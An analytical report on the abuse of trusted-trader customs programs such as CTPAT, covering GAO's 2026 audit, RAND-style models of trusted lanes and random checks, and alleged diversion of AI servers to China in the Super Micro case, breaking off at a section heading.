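Corrupt officials can be even harder to detect. Gerrit G., a customs officer in Rotterdam, worked in the department that selects containers for screening before they arrive. DutchNews' *Corrupt customs officer jailed for 14 years for pivotal role in Rotterdam* (2017) reports that he took his clients' containers out of the selection in return for 7.5 percent of the value of the drugs. The Daily Herald's *Prison for corrupt Customs officer* reports that the court tied him to at least two containers with 3,400 kilos of cocaine in 2014 and 2015, but suspected that these were only a small part of the total. Once a gang had emptied a container he cleared, no cocaine was left as evidence against him.

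The Sky ECC messages gave Belgian police a rare chance to see how much they had missed of the "black harbor", their name for the chains of corrupt port employees, drivers and others who helped traffickers. The police had hoped to shut it down. "We didn't know it was going to be so wide," Kurt Boudry, a senior officer in the federal police, told OCCRP.

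## How often certified companies are involved, and what follows

Individual cases can't show how common abuse is among certified companies, but CBP keeps a log of security incidents involving CTPAT members. In January 2026, GAO published an audit of that log covering fiscal 2020 through 2024. CBP recorded about 215,000 cargo security incidents in those five years, and about 2,200 of them, or 1 percent, involved at least one member. Those 2,200 incidents involved 480 members, about 4 percent of the program, and 160 of these members were involved more than once.

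CT Strategies, a consultancy that advises companies on CTPAT, took the 1 percent as support for the program's approach of certifying low-risk companies. That figure can't be meaningfully compared with the members' 51 percent share of imports by value, because the two percentages measure such different things. Comparing them would make certified cargo look about 100 times safer than the rest.

### Why 1 percent can't be set against 51 percent

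The 51 percent is a share of dollars, while the 1 percent is a share of seizures, whatever their size. Express carriers, which deliver parcels door to door, were involved in 81 percent of all incidents. A parcel containing one counterfeit watch counts as much as a ton of cocaine. The nearly 20 tons seized on the MSC Gayane, just before the audit's period, would have counted as a single incident.

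Without the express shipments, about 41,000 incidents remain, and the members' 2,200 would be about 5 percent of them. This calculation from GAO's tables assumes that none of the members' incidents involved express parcels. GAO's breakdown of members has no category for express carriers, so some courier incidents may be listed under air carriers. Removing those would lower the 5 percent.

Officers also inspect members' cargo less, so they have fewer chances to find contraband in it. If members sent half of all shipments, carried contraband as often as everyone else, and were examined a fifth as often, they would account for only one in six finds.

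GAO's audit gives no examination rates that could correct for this. The nearest published figure is the over $47 million that members saved through reduced examinations in fiscal 2024, according to CT Strategies' *CTPAT 2024 Impact Report*, a summary of CBP's own report. Without the average cost of an examination, nobody can convert those savings into a number of shipments left unopened.

### The share by type of transport

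GAO's tables allow a rough comparison within each type of transport. The shares below are calculations, not GAO's findings. The truck row combines three kinds of member trucking company and two truck categories from CBP's seizure data.

| Transport | All incidents | Incidents linked to member carriers | Calculated share | Member carriers involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 21,636 | 888 | 4% | 31 |
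| Sea | 10,696 | 654 | 6% | 34 |
| Truck | 4,661 | 310 | 7% | 133 |
| Rail | 323 | 208 | 64% | 22 |

The high rail figure may only mean that members run most of the trains. It is also the least reliable of the four. In fiscal 2020, CBP's log linked member rail carriers to 62 incidents, but the seizure data contain only 52 train incidents for that year, which would make the members' share an impossible 119 percent.

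The two sources must therefore cover different events. CBP's seizure database leaves out incidents in which officers seized nothing, such as most cases of people entering the country illegally. Staff who maintain the CTPAT log also search other systems. GAO's examples include a rail carrier that transported two people across the southwest border, so stowaways on trains could appear in the log but not in the seizure total. Double counting may explain the rest of the difference.

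By contrast, the air and sea shares of 4 and 6 percent look low if members carry much of the freight in these categories and carrying a load counts as involvement. Members may carry little of the cargo in which officers find contraband, or staff may have logged only some of the incidents on members' planes and ships. The second explanation seems more likely for sea carriers, whose logged incidents jumped from 37 to 417 in a single year after CBP changed what it recorded.

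### Big carriers and small importers

The 4 percent figure for members combines types of business with very different rates. Air and sea carriers together make up less than 1 percent of the program, or fewer than about 110 companies. Since 65 of them were involved in at least one incident, their rate was probably well over half. Importers make up 30 percent, or about 3,300 companies, and 49 of them were involved, a rate of about 1.5 percent.

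Among the companies involved, air carriers averaged about 29 incidents each and importers just over one. The difference probably has more to do with the number of shipments than with honesty. An airline carries goods for thousands of senders it knows little about, so sooner or later one of them will send something illegal, while an importer handles its own orders. A company's raw count therefore mostly reflects how much cargo it handles, and CBP would need to divide that count by the number of shipments to learn which carriers perform badly.

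Customs brokers, who file import paperwork for clients, were the largest group among the 480 companies, with 153. A broker may never see the cargo, so its name on the paperwork for a smuggled load is weak evidence against it. Trucking companies that cross the Mexican border accounted for 66 incidents in five years, under 3 percent of the total, whereas Mexican truckers had half of the violations that the Associated Press reported in 2009. These two figures do not show a trend, because the log now covers many other kinds of incident.

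### The fourfold rise in 2024

Incidents involving members rose from 245 in fiscal 2023 to 1,043 in fiscal 2024, counted by type of incident, while all cargo incidents rose by only 19 percent. CBP officials told GAO that around this time they began recording seizures of chemicals used to make fentanyl and seizures involving small trademark violations.

| Type of incident involving members | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 |
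|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 200 | 99 |
| Prescription and over-the-counter medicines | 13 | 130 |
| Intellectual property | 0 | 374 |
| "Other", such as ammunition, weapons parts and unsafe products | 16 | 371 |
| People entering without inspection | 15 | 32 |
| Remaining categories | 1 | 37 |

The officials' explanation fits the figures, since intellectual property and "other" incidents account for about 90 percent of the increase. The explanation also weakens GAO's 1 percent result. Counterfeits were the most common type of incident in cargo as a whole, at 39 percent, but the log contains only two intellectual property incidents involving members in the four years before 2024. For most of the period, GAO was therefore comparing seizure data that included counterfeits with a log that hardly recorded them. Members' share of all incidents was about 0.7 percent in those four years and 2.3 percent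 in 2024.

Part of the fall in drug incidents may be due to relabelling. Drug and medicine incidents together rose slightly, from 213 to 229, and CBP's main seizure database counts both as drugs. Staff may also have put some of the fentanyl chemicals under "other". The figures give little reason to think that drug smuggling through members' supply chains halved in a year.

### What the log leaves out

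Staff at CTPAT headquarters build the log by searching the previous day's seizures for members' names and typing the details into a spreadsheet. If a field office learns of an incident, or a member reports one, staff describe it in a separate system, the CTPAT Portal, not the spreadsheet. The program's acting director told GAO that, to his knowledge, members seldom report incidents. Other officials could not say how many incidents came from the field.

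Self-reports would be especially useful because they can show security working. A trucking company that notices a broken seal and calls customs has done what the program asks. But if smugglers tampered with the trailer and left nothing to seize, the seizure database has no record of it. It therefore captures failures better than it captures attempts that a member stopped.

Errors in the entries make even the recorded incidents hard to study. GAO found that 39 percent of the records did not describe the goods seized. Newark has both an airport and a seaport, and nine records identified which one was involved. Another 323 either did not identify it, named the wrong state or misspelled the location, so the log could not be used to determine whether smugglers used the airport or the seaport more.

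Some seizures also appear in the log several times. The 1,493 records without a description are 39 percent of the total, so the log must hold about 3,800 records for roughly 2,200 incidents. When a seizure involves several members, staff are supposed to enter the quantity for one member and zero for the others. In one case, they entered the same amount for each of four members, so adding up the records would give four times the quantity seized.

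The log does not reliably separate insiders, guilty owners and victims. A company whose driver took a bribe can have the same entry as one whose container a stranger broke into. The log therefore cannot be compared with the World Customs Organization's estimate that insiders played a part in 68 percent of maritime drug seizures.

### How CBP responded to incidents

CBP has a procedure for telling such companies apart, called a post-incident analysis. Staff follow standard steps to decide which members were culpable and whether to suspend or remove them. CBP's written guidance required an analysis for every incident involving a member, but in five years staff completed 35, fewer than 2 for every 100 incidents.

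Officials said that staff first ask the member for information and carry out a full analysis only if program leaders tell them to. The officials also called the written guidance outdated. Fully investigating every small trademark violation would waste time, but few serious cases get a full analysis either. Members had 1,122 drug incidents in the period, and at least 97 percent of those incidents received no full analysis.

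Staffing was probably not the only reason. CT Strategies reports that CTPAT carried out more than 2,400 validations in 2024. Analysing that year's 99 drug incidents would have added only about 4 percent to that caseload, although one investigation may take much longer than a validation. Officials also told GAO that they had not planned for responding to incidents, partly because they did not expect members to be involved in any.

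#### How many members lost their status

GAO reports that CBP suspended or removed 166 of the 480 members involved, or 35 percent. But later in the same audit, GAO describes the 166 as records of enforcement actions, and it found 30 instances of what appeared to be the same suspension entered more than once. CBP officials reviewed one example and confirmed that it was a duplicate. If each instance added one extra record, CBP took 136 actions. That would be 28 percent of the members involved if each action was against a different company, and less if CBP acted against any company more than once.

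GAO judged the enforcement data too unreliable for its purposes, so the 35 percent figure deserves little weight. About 60 percent of the records lacked at least one piece of information. In 24 cases, officials recorded that they had removed a company over a security incident but not what kind of incident it was.

Where the records give the type and place of the incident, most actions followed drug smuggling and most concerned incidents at the southwest border. Air and sea carriers had most of the incidents, but CBP seems to have penalized mainly companies around the Mexican border. This may be sensible, because drugs in a truck that one company controls implicate that company's staff more directly than an illicit parcel on an airliner implicates the airline. GAO's data are too poor to show whether CBP reasoned that way.

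#### The airline that kept its status

GAO read the files of five randomly chosen members to see how CBP made its decisions. It found eight incidents that CBP staff had decided not to investigate, without recording why. One involved a seizure of prescription medicine in September 2021 and an air carrier that GAO does not name. The carrier kept its status and was involved in another 37 incidents before CBP suspended it in October 2023.

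CBP reinstated the carrier in April 2024. The carrier had been involved in three incidents while suspended, and it was involved in another on the day it was reinstated. By the end of September 2024, it had been involved in 76 incidents since reinstatement, and GAO found no sign that CBP had taken further action by then. The total, including the first seizure, was 117 incidents in about three years.

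Incidents rose from about one and a half a month before the suspension to about 14 a month after it. CBP's new recording practice probably explains much of the increase, because logged incidents for all member air carriers roughly quadrupled that year. The three incidents during the suspension don't show that it worked, either. A suspended company should face more examinations, which should turn up more contraband, but staff who search seizures for members' names may have paid less attention to a company that was out of the program.

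GAO does not say that the airline or its employees did anything wrong. Smugglers may have been using the airline just as they use the post. But CBP had classed the carrier as low-risk, and as the incidents reached ten and then forty, someone should have had to explain why that rating was still right.

#### The case for patience

The law allows CBP to suspend or remove a member that fails to meet the program's requirements but does not oblige it to. Officials said they first try to work with the member to fix any weakness, and that they consider all the circumstances of each case before deciding. This approach is reasonable, because expelling every company that smugglers had used would punish victims and end CBP's influence over their security. It would also give members a strong reason not to report problems they found.

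CBP kept too little evidence of this work, which weakens its position. When staff record only that they will not investigate, a reader of the file cannot tell whether they had a sound reason or were too busy. GAO accepted that CBP could sometimes settle a problem without reducing a member's benefits. It asked for written criteria and a recorded reason for each decision, so that a supervisor could tell why a repeat offender was still in the program.

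The membership criteria were also long out of date. The law requires CBP to review them every year, but officials said the 2020 revision was the first since 2001, so for almost two decades a company could have met them with security designed for the threats of 2001. CBP had not published a strategic plan for the program since 2004. GAO pointed out that with proper performance measures, CBP might find that members' involvement in incidents had not improved and that it should stop lowering their risk scores.

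### What has changed since January 2026

CBP accepted all six of GAO's recommendations, and GAO marked them all as implemented after CBP supplied documents between February and May 2026. Officials said they would now record all incidents in the CTPAT Portal. Staff will check a random sample each quarter, including incidents that members or field offices reported. CBP also wrote a procedure for reviewing the security criteria every year, a fiscal 2027 work plan that sets aside resources for incidents, and a five-year plan with performance measures.

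The change most relevant to the airline is a table that matches types of incident with enforcement actions. Staff use it alongside the findings of their investigation and any mitigating or aggravating factors. There are also written criteria for immediate suspension, partial suspension and removal. A member with dozens of incidents should now be harder to overlook, as long as staff count its incidents together.

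GAO closed the recommendations because CBP had produced the plans and procedures. GAO's account does not include results from any quarterly check or any figures on suspensions since the change. If staff draw the sample for these checks from incidents already in the Portal, they can correct a misspelled port or a missing drug type, but they will not find an incident that nobody entered. Comparing a sample of seizures with the Portal would test for missing incidents.

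CTPAT status is becoming more valuable. In June 2026, the White House's executive order *Strengthening Customs Enforcement* directed DHS to require foreign importers making formal customs entries to be validated in CTPAT, if they are eligible, or to use a CTPAT-validated customs broker. TLR, a customs broker that stands to gain business from the requirement, wrote in its *Client Alert* (2026) that CBP had published the rule on foreign importers and that it takes effect on January 5, 2027.

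A foreign smuggler who could not pass validation would then have a reason to look for a careless broker with the right status, much as a dishonest air shipper might look for a lenient freight forwarder. To counter this, the order calls for maximum penalties for brokers who fail to check their clients or repeatedly represent offenders. CBP is also considering closer checks on members' goods. Its *Heightened Import Disclosures for Supply Chain Visibility* (2026) asked whether members should have to use technology that traces their supply chains, and whether CBP should be able to see the results.

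The order also bars importers from bringing in goods unless they are in "good standing", which an importer would lose if CBP found that it had illegally imported fentanyl. To apply this fairly, CBP will have to establish whether the importer knew about the drugs or a stranger hid them in its cargo. For CTPAT members, the post-incident analysis was meant to settle that question, but staff completed only 35 of them in five years.

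## When a trusted lane still improves security despite abuse

A trusted lane can let some smugglers through and still reduce smuggling overall, if officers use the time they save to catch more smugglers elsewhere. That depends on how many smugglers get into the lane, which we can't tell from CBP's incident log. Models of the trade-off at least show which numbers matter.

The most useful model is in *Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program*, a RAND working paper by Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette (2011). They asked whether lighter airport screening for vetted passengers would let more or fewer terrorists through. In their model, terrorists could apply for trusted status themselves, trick or force an honest member into carrying a weapon, or recruit someone who already had the status. Smugglers have done much the same by threatening drivers and by using their own export companies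 and honest importers' containers. A 2012 journal version with the same title kept the main finding, that abuse reduces the benefit of a trusted lane but doesn't always eliminate it.

### How the model works

Jackson and colleagues took their formula for detection from research on the theory of search published in 1956:

P = 1 − e^(−γt)

P is the probability of finding a hidden item, t is the time spent searching, and γ sets how quickly the probability rises with time. Each additional minute of searching raises P by less than the one before. Jackson and colleagues let t stand for all search resources, including staff and equipment. They also assumed that the total stays constant, so everything saved on trusted travelers goes into searching other travelers.

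In the paper's example, screeners detect 60 percent of attackers and miss 40 percent before the program starts. Half of all travelers then become trusted, and screeners halve the effort they spend on each of them. Everyone else gets 1.5 times the original effort. Under the formula, screeners miss 0.4^0.5, or 63 percent, of attackers with half the effort and 0.4^1.5, or 25 percent, with 1.5 times the effort. Detection therefore falls 23 points, to about 37 percent, in the trusted lane but rises only 15 points, to about 75 percent, in the other, because extra searching brings diminishing returns.

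### The break-even point

The paper doesn't give a break-even point for this example, but its formula yields one. If x is the share of attackers who use the trusted lane, the program matches uniform screening when

0.368x + 0.747(1 − x) = 0.600

This gives x ≈ 0.39. The program catches more attackers than uniform screening if fewer than about 39 percent of them use the trusted lane. Since half of all travelers use that lane, halving the search there is justified only if a trusted traveler is no more than about 63 percent as likely as other travelers to be an attacker.

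The break-even depends on how much screeners reduce their effort on trusted travelers. The same calculation puts it at 44 percent if they reduce their effort by a quarter and 33 percent if they reduce it by three quarters. It also depends on how good the original screening was. When screeners halve their effort, the break-even is 47 percent if screening originally detected 20 percent of attackers, but only 24 percent if it detected 90 percent. Customs officers probably miss far more than airport screeners, since they never open most containers, so a trusted lane at a port can tolerate more abuse than one at an airport.

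Diminishing returns matter less if officers either search a truck completely or let it through unsearched. Moving a full search from a trusted truck to an untrusted one then lowers detection in the trusted lane by as much as it raises detection in the other, and the break-even equals the trusted share of traffic. If half the trucks are trusted, the break-even is 50 percent.

Seizure counts can make a failing program look effective. At the break-even point in the airport example, where the program no longer improves security, 39 percent of attackers use the trusted lane, but screeners there catch so few of them that the lane produces only 24 percent of all catches. An official who saw that the trusted lane carried half the traffic but produced only about a quarter of the seizures might well conclude that the vetting worked.

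### What each kind of abuse does to the result

Jackson and colleagues studied terrorists who apply for the status by imagining 100 attempts a year to get through screening that detects 80 percent of them. Without a program, 20 attempts succeed. They then compared background checks. The weaker check in the table rejects 70 percent of terrorists who apply and 20 percent of innocent applicants. The stronger one rejects 90 percent of terrorists and 10 percent of innocent applicants. In every row, half of the traveling public applies and officials choose the best possible cut in screening, up to 75 percent.

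| Share of terrorists who apply | Attempts that succeed, weaker check | Attempts that succeed, stronger check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 7.5 |
| 5% | 9.8 | 7.8 |
| 25% | 13.3 | 8.9 |
| 50% | 16.7 | 10.4 |
| All | 19.6 | 13.3 |

Even when every terrorist applies, both versions are better than no program, because most of them fail the check and face the tougher search in the ordinary lane. But the result for the weaker check depends on officials choosing a small cut of about 16 percent. If they chose the maximum, the formula implies that about 26 attempts would succeed, more than with no program.

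The program's popularity also matters, because a small program frees few resources. If only 10 percent of the public and a quarter of terrorists apply, no cut in members' screening would improve security under the weaker check. Wrongly rejecting honest applicants does less harm than accepting terrorists, because it only slightly reduces the resources freed.

Jackson and colleagues point out that officials would never know exactly what share of terrorists apply for trusted status. They therefore recommend designing a program that beats uniform screening however much officials reduce screening for trusted members, even if it falls short of the theoretical best. That advice suits customs because nobody has published the share of traffickers who seek trusted status.

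#### People who are tricked or forced

A background check is little help when an attacker coerces or tricks someone into carrying a weapon, because the person who passes the check is honest. The Provisional IRA forced people with no ties to it to carry weapons through security cordons, and in 1986 Nezar Hindawi hid a bomb in the hand luggage of his girlfriend, who knew nothing about it. Jackson and colleagues therefore keep a minimum level of screening for everyone, set at a quarter of the ordinary level. This keeps some chance of finding the weapon or noticing that a traveler is frightened.

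They call the figure of a quarter arbitrary and don't estimate how many attackers would use coercion. For smuggling, this is the model's biggest gap, because the known cases often involve drivers under threat or companies whose containers a gang has borrowed. Each such case adds to the share of contraband in the trusted lane, however good the vetting is. In the example with a 39 percent break-even, a program whose vetting kept out every criminal applicant would still fail if traffickers could get 40 percent of their loads into honest members' trucks.

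#### People recruited after the check

The remedy for members who turn to terrorism after joining is to repeat the background check. Jackson and colleagues thought six months of trusted status was long enough to be a concern if the program greatly reduced screening. They suggested one or two extra checks a year, at partly random times so that nobody could plan around them. The extra checks might double or triple the cost per member, and a higher fee or more intrusive questions could drive honest travelers away.

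More frequent checks, like the database searches CBP already repeats for FAST drivers, help only if recruitment leaves some trace. A driver who accepted a bribe last week may have no new debts, contacts or arrests for investigators to find.

### If nobody reinvests the savings

All these benefits come from putting more effort into inspecting everyone else. If the agency cuts the spare officers instead of reassigning them, detection stays at 60 percent in the ordinary lane but falls to 37 percent in the trusted lane, and the program does harm if even one attacker uses the trusted lane. If the agency reinvests half the savings, the break-even falls from 39 to about 26 percent.

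Jackson and colleagues note that an agency could take the savings as a budget cut. It could also spend them badly. Extra officers don't improve detection if they are idle, and a port usually can't add a tenth of an X-ray machine. CBP is short of staff to run its scanners, so any time saved on trusted trucks probably goes to other work, but that work might be clearing the queue faster rather than searching more trucks.

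Extra searches must also be able to find what people are hiding. Martonosi and Barnett (2006) observed in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?* that selecting suspicious passengers achieves little if the closer search is no better than the ordinary one. The computer system in use on September 11, 2001, flagged six of the 19 hijackers. Screeners stopped none of the 19, because even the closer search didn't look for the box cutters they carried.

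CBP may also have freed up less inspection effort than the program's rules suggest. In a survey of CTPAT members, 35 percent of 814 importers said CBP now inspected them less often, while 44 percent reported no change. CBP had sharply raised inspection levels for everyone after 2001, so members who noticed no change may still have avoided an increase. If inspections of members fell only slightly, CBP had little effort to shift to other cargo, but smugglers also had little to gain from the status.

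### Smugglers choose their lane

The break-even calculation uses a fixed share of attackers in the trusted lane, but attackers choose which lane to use. In the airport example, a trafficker who could use either lane would choose the one where officers miss 63 percent of attackers. The share stays below 39 percent because the trusted lane is hard to get into.

*Securing the Containerized Supply Chain* (Bakshi and Gans, 2010) models CTPAT as a game in which terrorists look for the container that gives them the best chance of success. Bakshi and Gans conclude that CBP should make that chance equal across all the containers it inspects, counting both the company's own security and the inspection at the port. Containers that already give attackers a lower chance need no further inspection.

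Suppose a terrorist has a 90 percent chance of getting a weapon into an ordinary container and past routine checks, but only a 50 percent chance with a CTPAT member's container, because members have better locks and guards. If a full inspection always finds the weapon, CBP should inspect 44 percent of ordinary containers. Both routes then offer the terrorist a 50 percent chance. Inspecting more ordinary containers would not help, because the terrorist would switch to a member's container.

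This is the best theoretical case for lighter inspection of trusted companies, but it depends on their security being real. A company owned by a smuggler needs at least as much inspection as any other, and CBP can't tell in advance which members smugglers own.

Even honest members have a reason to let their promised security measures lapse, since they get lighter inspection either way. Importers in the survey spent an average of about $66,000 on compliance in 2005, compared with about $35,000 on security in the year before they joined. Bakshi and Gans conclude that CBP must audit members and impose the highest penalty allowed on those that don't comply. They assume that an audit always reveals whether a member complies, which is optimistic because CBP announces its joint visits 30 days ahead.

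*Securing Containerized Supply Chain through Public and Private Partnership* (Nikoofal, Pourakbar and Gümüş, 2022) studies a similar game in which the adversary sees each company's investment in security before choosing a target. It finds that the government should rank companies and recruit only some of them, and that a lane with no inspections can be justified only for very well defended companies. The model treats companies and the adversary as separate players, but some company owners and drivers have been adversaries themselves, which is a strong reason to keep the minimum level of screening that Jackson and colleagues recommend.

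### Repeated probing

Attackers can also learn how a system treats them by testing it. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) made this argument about the computer system that chose airline passengers for extra screening. A group could send members on harmless trips to learn which of them the system classified as low-risk, then give those members the leading roles in an attack. Using statistics and a simulation, the paper concluded that the system was ineffective, because members who had passed these tests would face only random checks and the profiling would add nothing.

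Martonosi and Barnett replied that this assumes an unlimited supply of members whom the authorities assess independently of one another. Intelligence services may notice that several of them know each other. A test can also lead the group to give up if it shows that the system selects their member for a closer search. In their example, ordinary screening catches a lone terrorist 20 percent of the time and the closer search 85 percent, and the system has a 60 percent chance of choosing this person for the closer search. The terrorist will attack only if the chance of success is at least 25 percent. Without a test, the chance is 41 percent, so the attack goes ahead. With a test, the terrorist learns 60 percent of the time that the chance is only 15 percent and gives up. Otherwise the terrorist attacks and succeeds 80 percent of the time, so the overall chance of a successful attack falls to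 32 percent.

The example shows that testing can backfire, but the result depends heavily on there being only one person. If two members test the system and it assesses them independently, there is a 64 percent chance that it rates at least one as low-risk. The chance of a successful attack is then about 51 percent, higher than without testing. Martonosi and Barnett say that similar examples are possible for larger groups, but a group with many members would give up only if it faced much worse odds.

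The reply is weaker still for smuggling. A terrorist who values a reputation for success may cancel a plan with a 15 percent chance of success, but a smuggler whose loads sell for ten times what they cost can make money even if only one in five gets through. Tests also cost a smuggler almost nothing, because lawful containers of bananas earn a profit while revealing how often customs looks inside. The Rotterdam hacker's clients didn't need to run tests, since he could look up how often an honest importer's containers were scanned.

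Smugglers can therefore turn a useful program into a harmful one as they learn how it works. If 20 percent of smuggled loads go through the trusted lane in its first year, a program like the one in the airport example catches more than uniform screening. If smugglers then notice that officers rarely search the lane, and recruit enough drivers to send half their loads through it, the program catches less than uniform screening, even though its rules and vetting haven't changed. An agency that measured the benefit only once, soon after the program started, would miss this change.

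#### What the model says about deterrence

Jackson and colleagues discuss deterrence at length but leave it out of their calculations. Their model assumes that terrorists who fail the background check go back to the ordinary lane and try again. In reality, the police might arrest some of them, and the interview might deter others from applying. Either effect would make the program better for security than they calculated. But an attacker who avoids the trusted lane might also choose an easier route that the model leaves out, such as getting a job at the airport, and that would make the program worse than they calculated.

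In Martonosi and Barnett's example, deterrence doubles the benefit of better screening. They assumed that the lowest chance of success that terrorists will accept is equally likely to be anywhere between 25 and 75 percent. Raising the chance of catching an attacker from 35 to 40 percent then cuts the chance of a successful attack from 52 to 42 percent, because screening catches more attackers and some terrorists no longer try.

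They also found that improving the basic search everyone receives is often the better investment. Screeners could gain those five points by improving detection by five points in both the basic and the closer search, for example with a better metal detector at the entrance. By their formula, the profiling system would have to become about 17 points better at recognizing terrorists to have the same effect. They admit that the inputs are educated guesses, and an agency might find it cheaper to improve its profiling by 17 points than its detectors by five.

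### The case for random checks

An agency can also search some trusted traffic at random. In the airport example, suppose screeners give a random 10 percent of trusted travelers the ordinary lane's search, on the same budget. The ordinary lane's search then drops from 1.5 to about 1.41 times the original, and detection there falls from 75 to 72 percent. Detection in the trusted lane rises from 37 to 40 percent. The table shows how many of 100 attackers would get through, calculated from the RAND formula.

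| Attackers in the trusted lane | Uniform screening | Trusted lane | Trusted lane with random checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 25 | 27 |
| 20 | 40 | 33 | 34 |
| 39 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 60 | 40 | 48 | 47 |
| 100 | 40 | 63 | 60 |

The break-even stays near 39 percent. Random checks on this scale slightly reduce both the benefit of a sound program and the damage from a compromised one. They won't make a lane improve security if most smugglers can use it.

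Random checks are also a weak deterrent to a single attack. In Martonosi and Barnett's example, a terrorist whom the system considers low-risk has an 80 percent chance of success, and a 10 percent random check reduces this only to about 74 percent. Screeners would have to search about 85 percent of low-risk passengers to reduce it below 25 percent, the lowest chance the terrorist would accept.

Smugglers are more exposed because they have to succeed repeatedly. If a driver carries drugs on 20 trips, each with a 10 percent chance of a random search, and a search finds the drugs 85 percent of the time, the driver has only about a 17 percent chance of never being caught that way. A gang can absorb the loss of one load, but it also loses the driver and perhaps the company's clean record, which took years to build.

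How often officers should search trusted traffic depends partly on how much safer it is. In *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, Press worked out the best way to find one guilty person in a large population by repeated random checks. If p is the probability that a person is guilty and q is the chance that each check falls on them, the average number of checks needed is the sum of p/q over the population. That sum is smallest when q is proportional to the square root of p. Someone nine times as likely as average to be a terrorist should therefore face three times as many checks, according to Scientific American's *Face Value*. Searching in direct proportion to risk is no better than ignoring risk, because officers keep searching the same suspicious but innocent people.

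Under this square-root rule, searching ordinary trucks nine times as often as trusted ones would be best only if an ordinary truck were 81 times as likely as a trusted one to belong to the guilty party. The rule works better for finding a company that smuggles repeatedly than for finding one particular load, because searching an innocent company again is mostly wasted effort, while any new truck could be carrying contraband. It also depends on accurate risk estimates and on smugglers not adapting. Still, it is a good argument against letting a favorable score reduce inspections almost to zero.

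Random checks in both lanes would also show how much safer the trusted lane is, a comparison missing from the 2009 reports on Mexican carriers. Contraband may be so rare that collecting enough data would be slow. Suppose one trusted truck in 1,000 carried drugs, and officers searched a random tenth of the roughly 700 trucks a day that used Laredo's fast lane in 2009. At the ordinary lane's detection rate, they would find about 18 loads in a year. That would be enough for a rough estimate, but smugglers could change their habits in that time.

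All of this depends on smugglers not knowing which trucks officers will pick. In response to a warning that travelers could tell from their boarding pass bar code whether they would get a full check, *Airline Passenger Screening Can Be Random* proposed rolling a pair of dice at the checkpoint. Customs could likewise choose at random when each truck arrives, in a way that the officer in the booth can't predict or overrule. It would also have to withhold the advance notice that some AEO holders get.

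Readers of *RAND Corporation on Trusted Traveler* (Schneier, 2011), a post on a security blog, raised two further objections to the RAND study. The first was that a trusted traveler could carry a weapon through and hand it to someone else beyond the checkpoint. The calculation can handle this if x counts weapons instead of attackers, just as a customs agency should count loads instead of guilty companies. The second was that a single attack by a trusted traveler would be a political disaster, however many attacks the program had prevented. Jackson and colleagues had already warned that a program might not survive its first failure, even if it was still improving security.

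## Documented use of front companies, insiders and borrowed accounts to obtain AI computing

People who want AI computing that a seller or government would refuse them can try to buy AI chips, rent time on chips in someone else's data center, or use an AI model that another company runs. Smugglers have to get a chip across a border, and an inspector can later look for it, but the seller can't easily take it back. Rented chips stay in the data center, and their owner can cut off the customer at any time. Someone using a model needs only a login and controls no hardware.

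Much of the public evidence concerns chips, because prosecutors have filed charges over them. The US Commerce Department has required a license to export certain advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, according to *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill 2025), an affidavit by one of the department's agents. Whether an export needs a license can depend on where the chips are going and who will use them, so a careful seller has to find out who the real customer is. This gives chip smugglers the same reason as cocaine traffickers to use the name of someone reputable.

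In their public accounts of these cases, prosecutors describe ordinary commercial relationships, not a formal status like CTPAT membership. The Singaporean company Megaspeed might be an exception, but there is little evidence for that.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds AI servers containing Nvidia chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they had a Southeast Asian company order servers that were meant for customers in China. That company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024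 and 2025. The group allegedly diverted at least $510 million worth in about three weeks in the spring of 2025.

Super Micro's compliance staff had doubts about the buyer, and as its orders grew, they put shipments on hold and began audits, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases so that the buyer would seem to have enough data-center space for its servers. If this is true, the company's trust in its own executives mattered more than its trust in the customer, because it is harder for a compliance officer to keep blocking an order that a co-founder wants than to question a stranger's.

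The buyer also had to show that it still had the servers. In August 2025 the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say the team inspected non-working replicas and the real servers had already gone to China. When the Commerce Department planned its own inspection that December, Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same replicas, and surveillance cameras recorded them at work. Sun is also accused of answering questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

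Audits like this were supposed to catch diversion. Nvidia had asked Super Micro and Dell to verify that customers in Southeast Asia still had their servers, according to a December 2024 report cited by Fortune (2025). But an auditor who only counts boxes can't tell real servers from replicas. Switching on a few servers chosen at random would have been a much stronger test, because a replica can't run a calculation even if it carries a serial number.

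The Justice Department's announcement doesn't explain how the investigation began. The earliest identifiable warning is the compliance staff's concern about the growing orders.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea is strong evidence that there was a conspiracy, but it doesn't prove what Liaw or Chang did. The plea agreement requires Sun to testify if prosecutors ask, and he has an obvious reason to help them before his sentencing in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang remains at large. Super Micro is not a defendant, and its chief executive has argued that the accused deceived the company.

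Prosecutors haven't named the Southeast Asian buyer. According to The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026), unnamed people told Bloomberg that the buyer was OBON, a Bangkok company behind Thailand's national AI effort, and that the Chinese technology group Alibaba was one of several end customers. Quartz reported that US authorities had not publicly accused either company. Alibaba said it had no business relationship with Super Micro or OBON and had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centers. If Bloomberg's sources are right about OBON, its role in a national program would have made very large orders look normal, much as years of fruit imports did for the company in the Algeciras case.

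### An order the seller stopped

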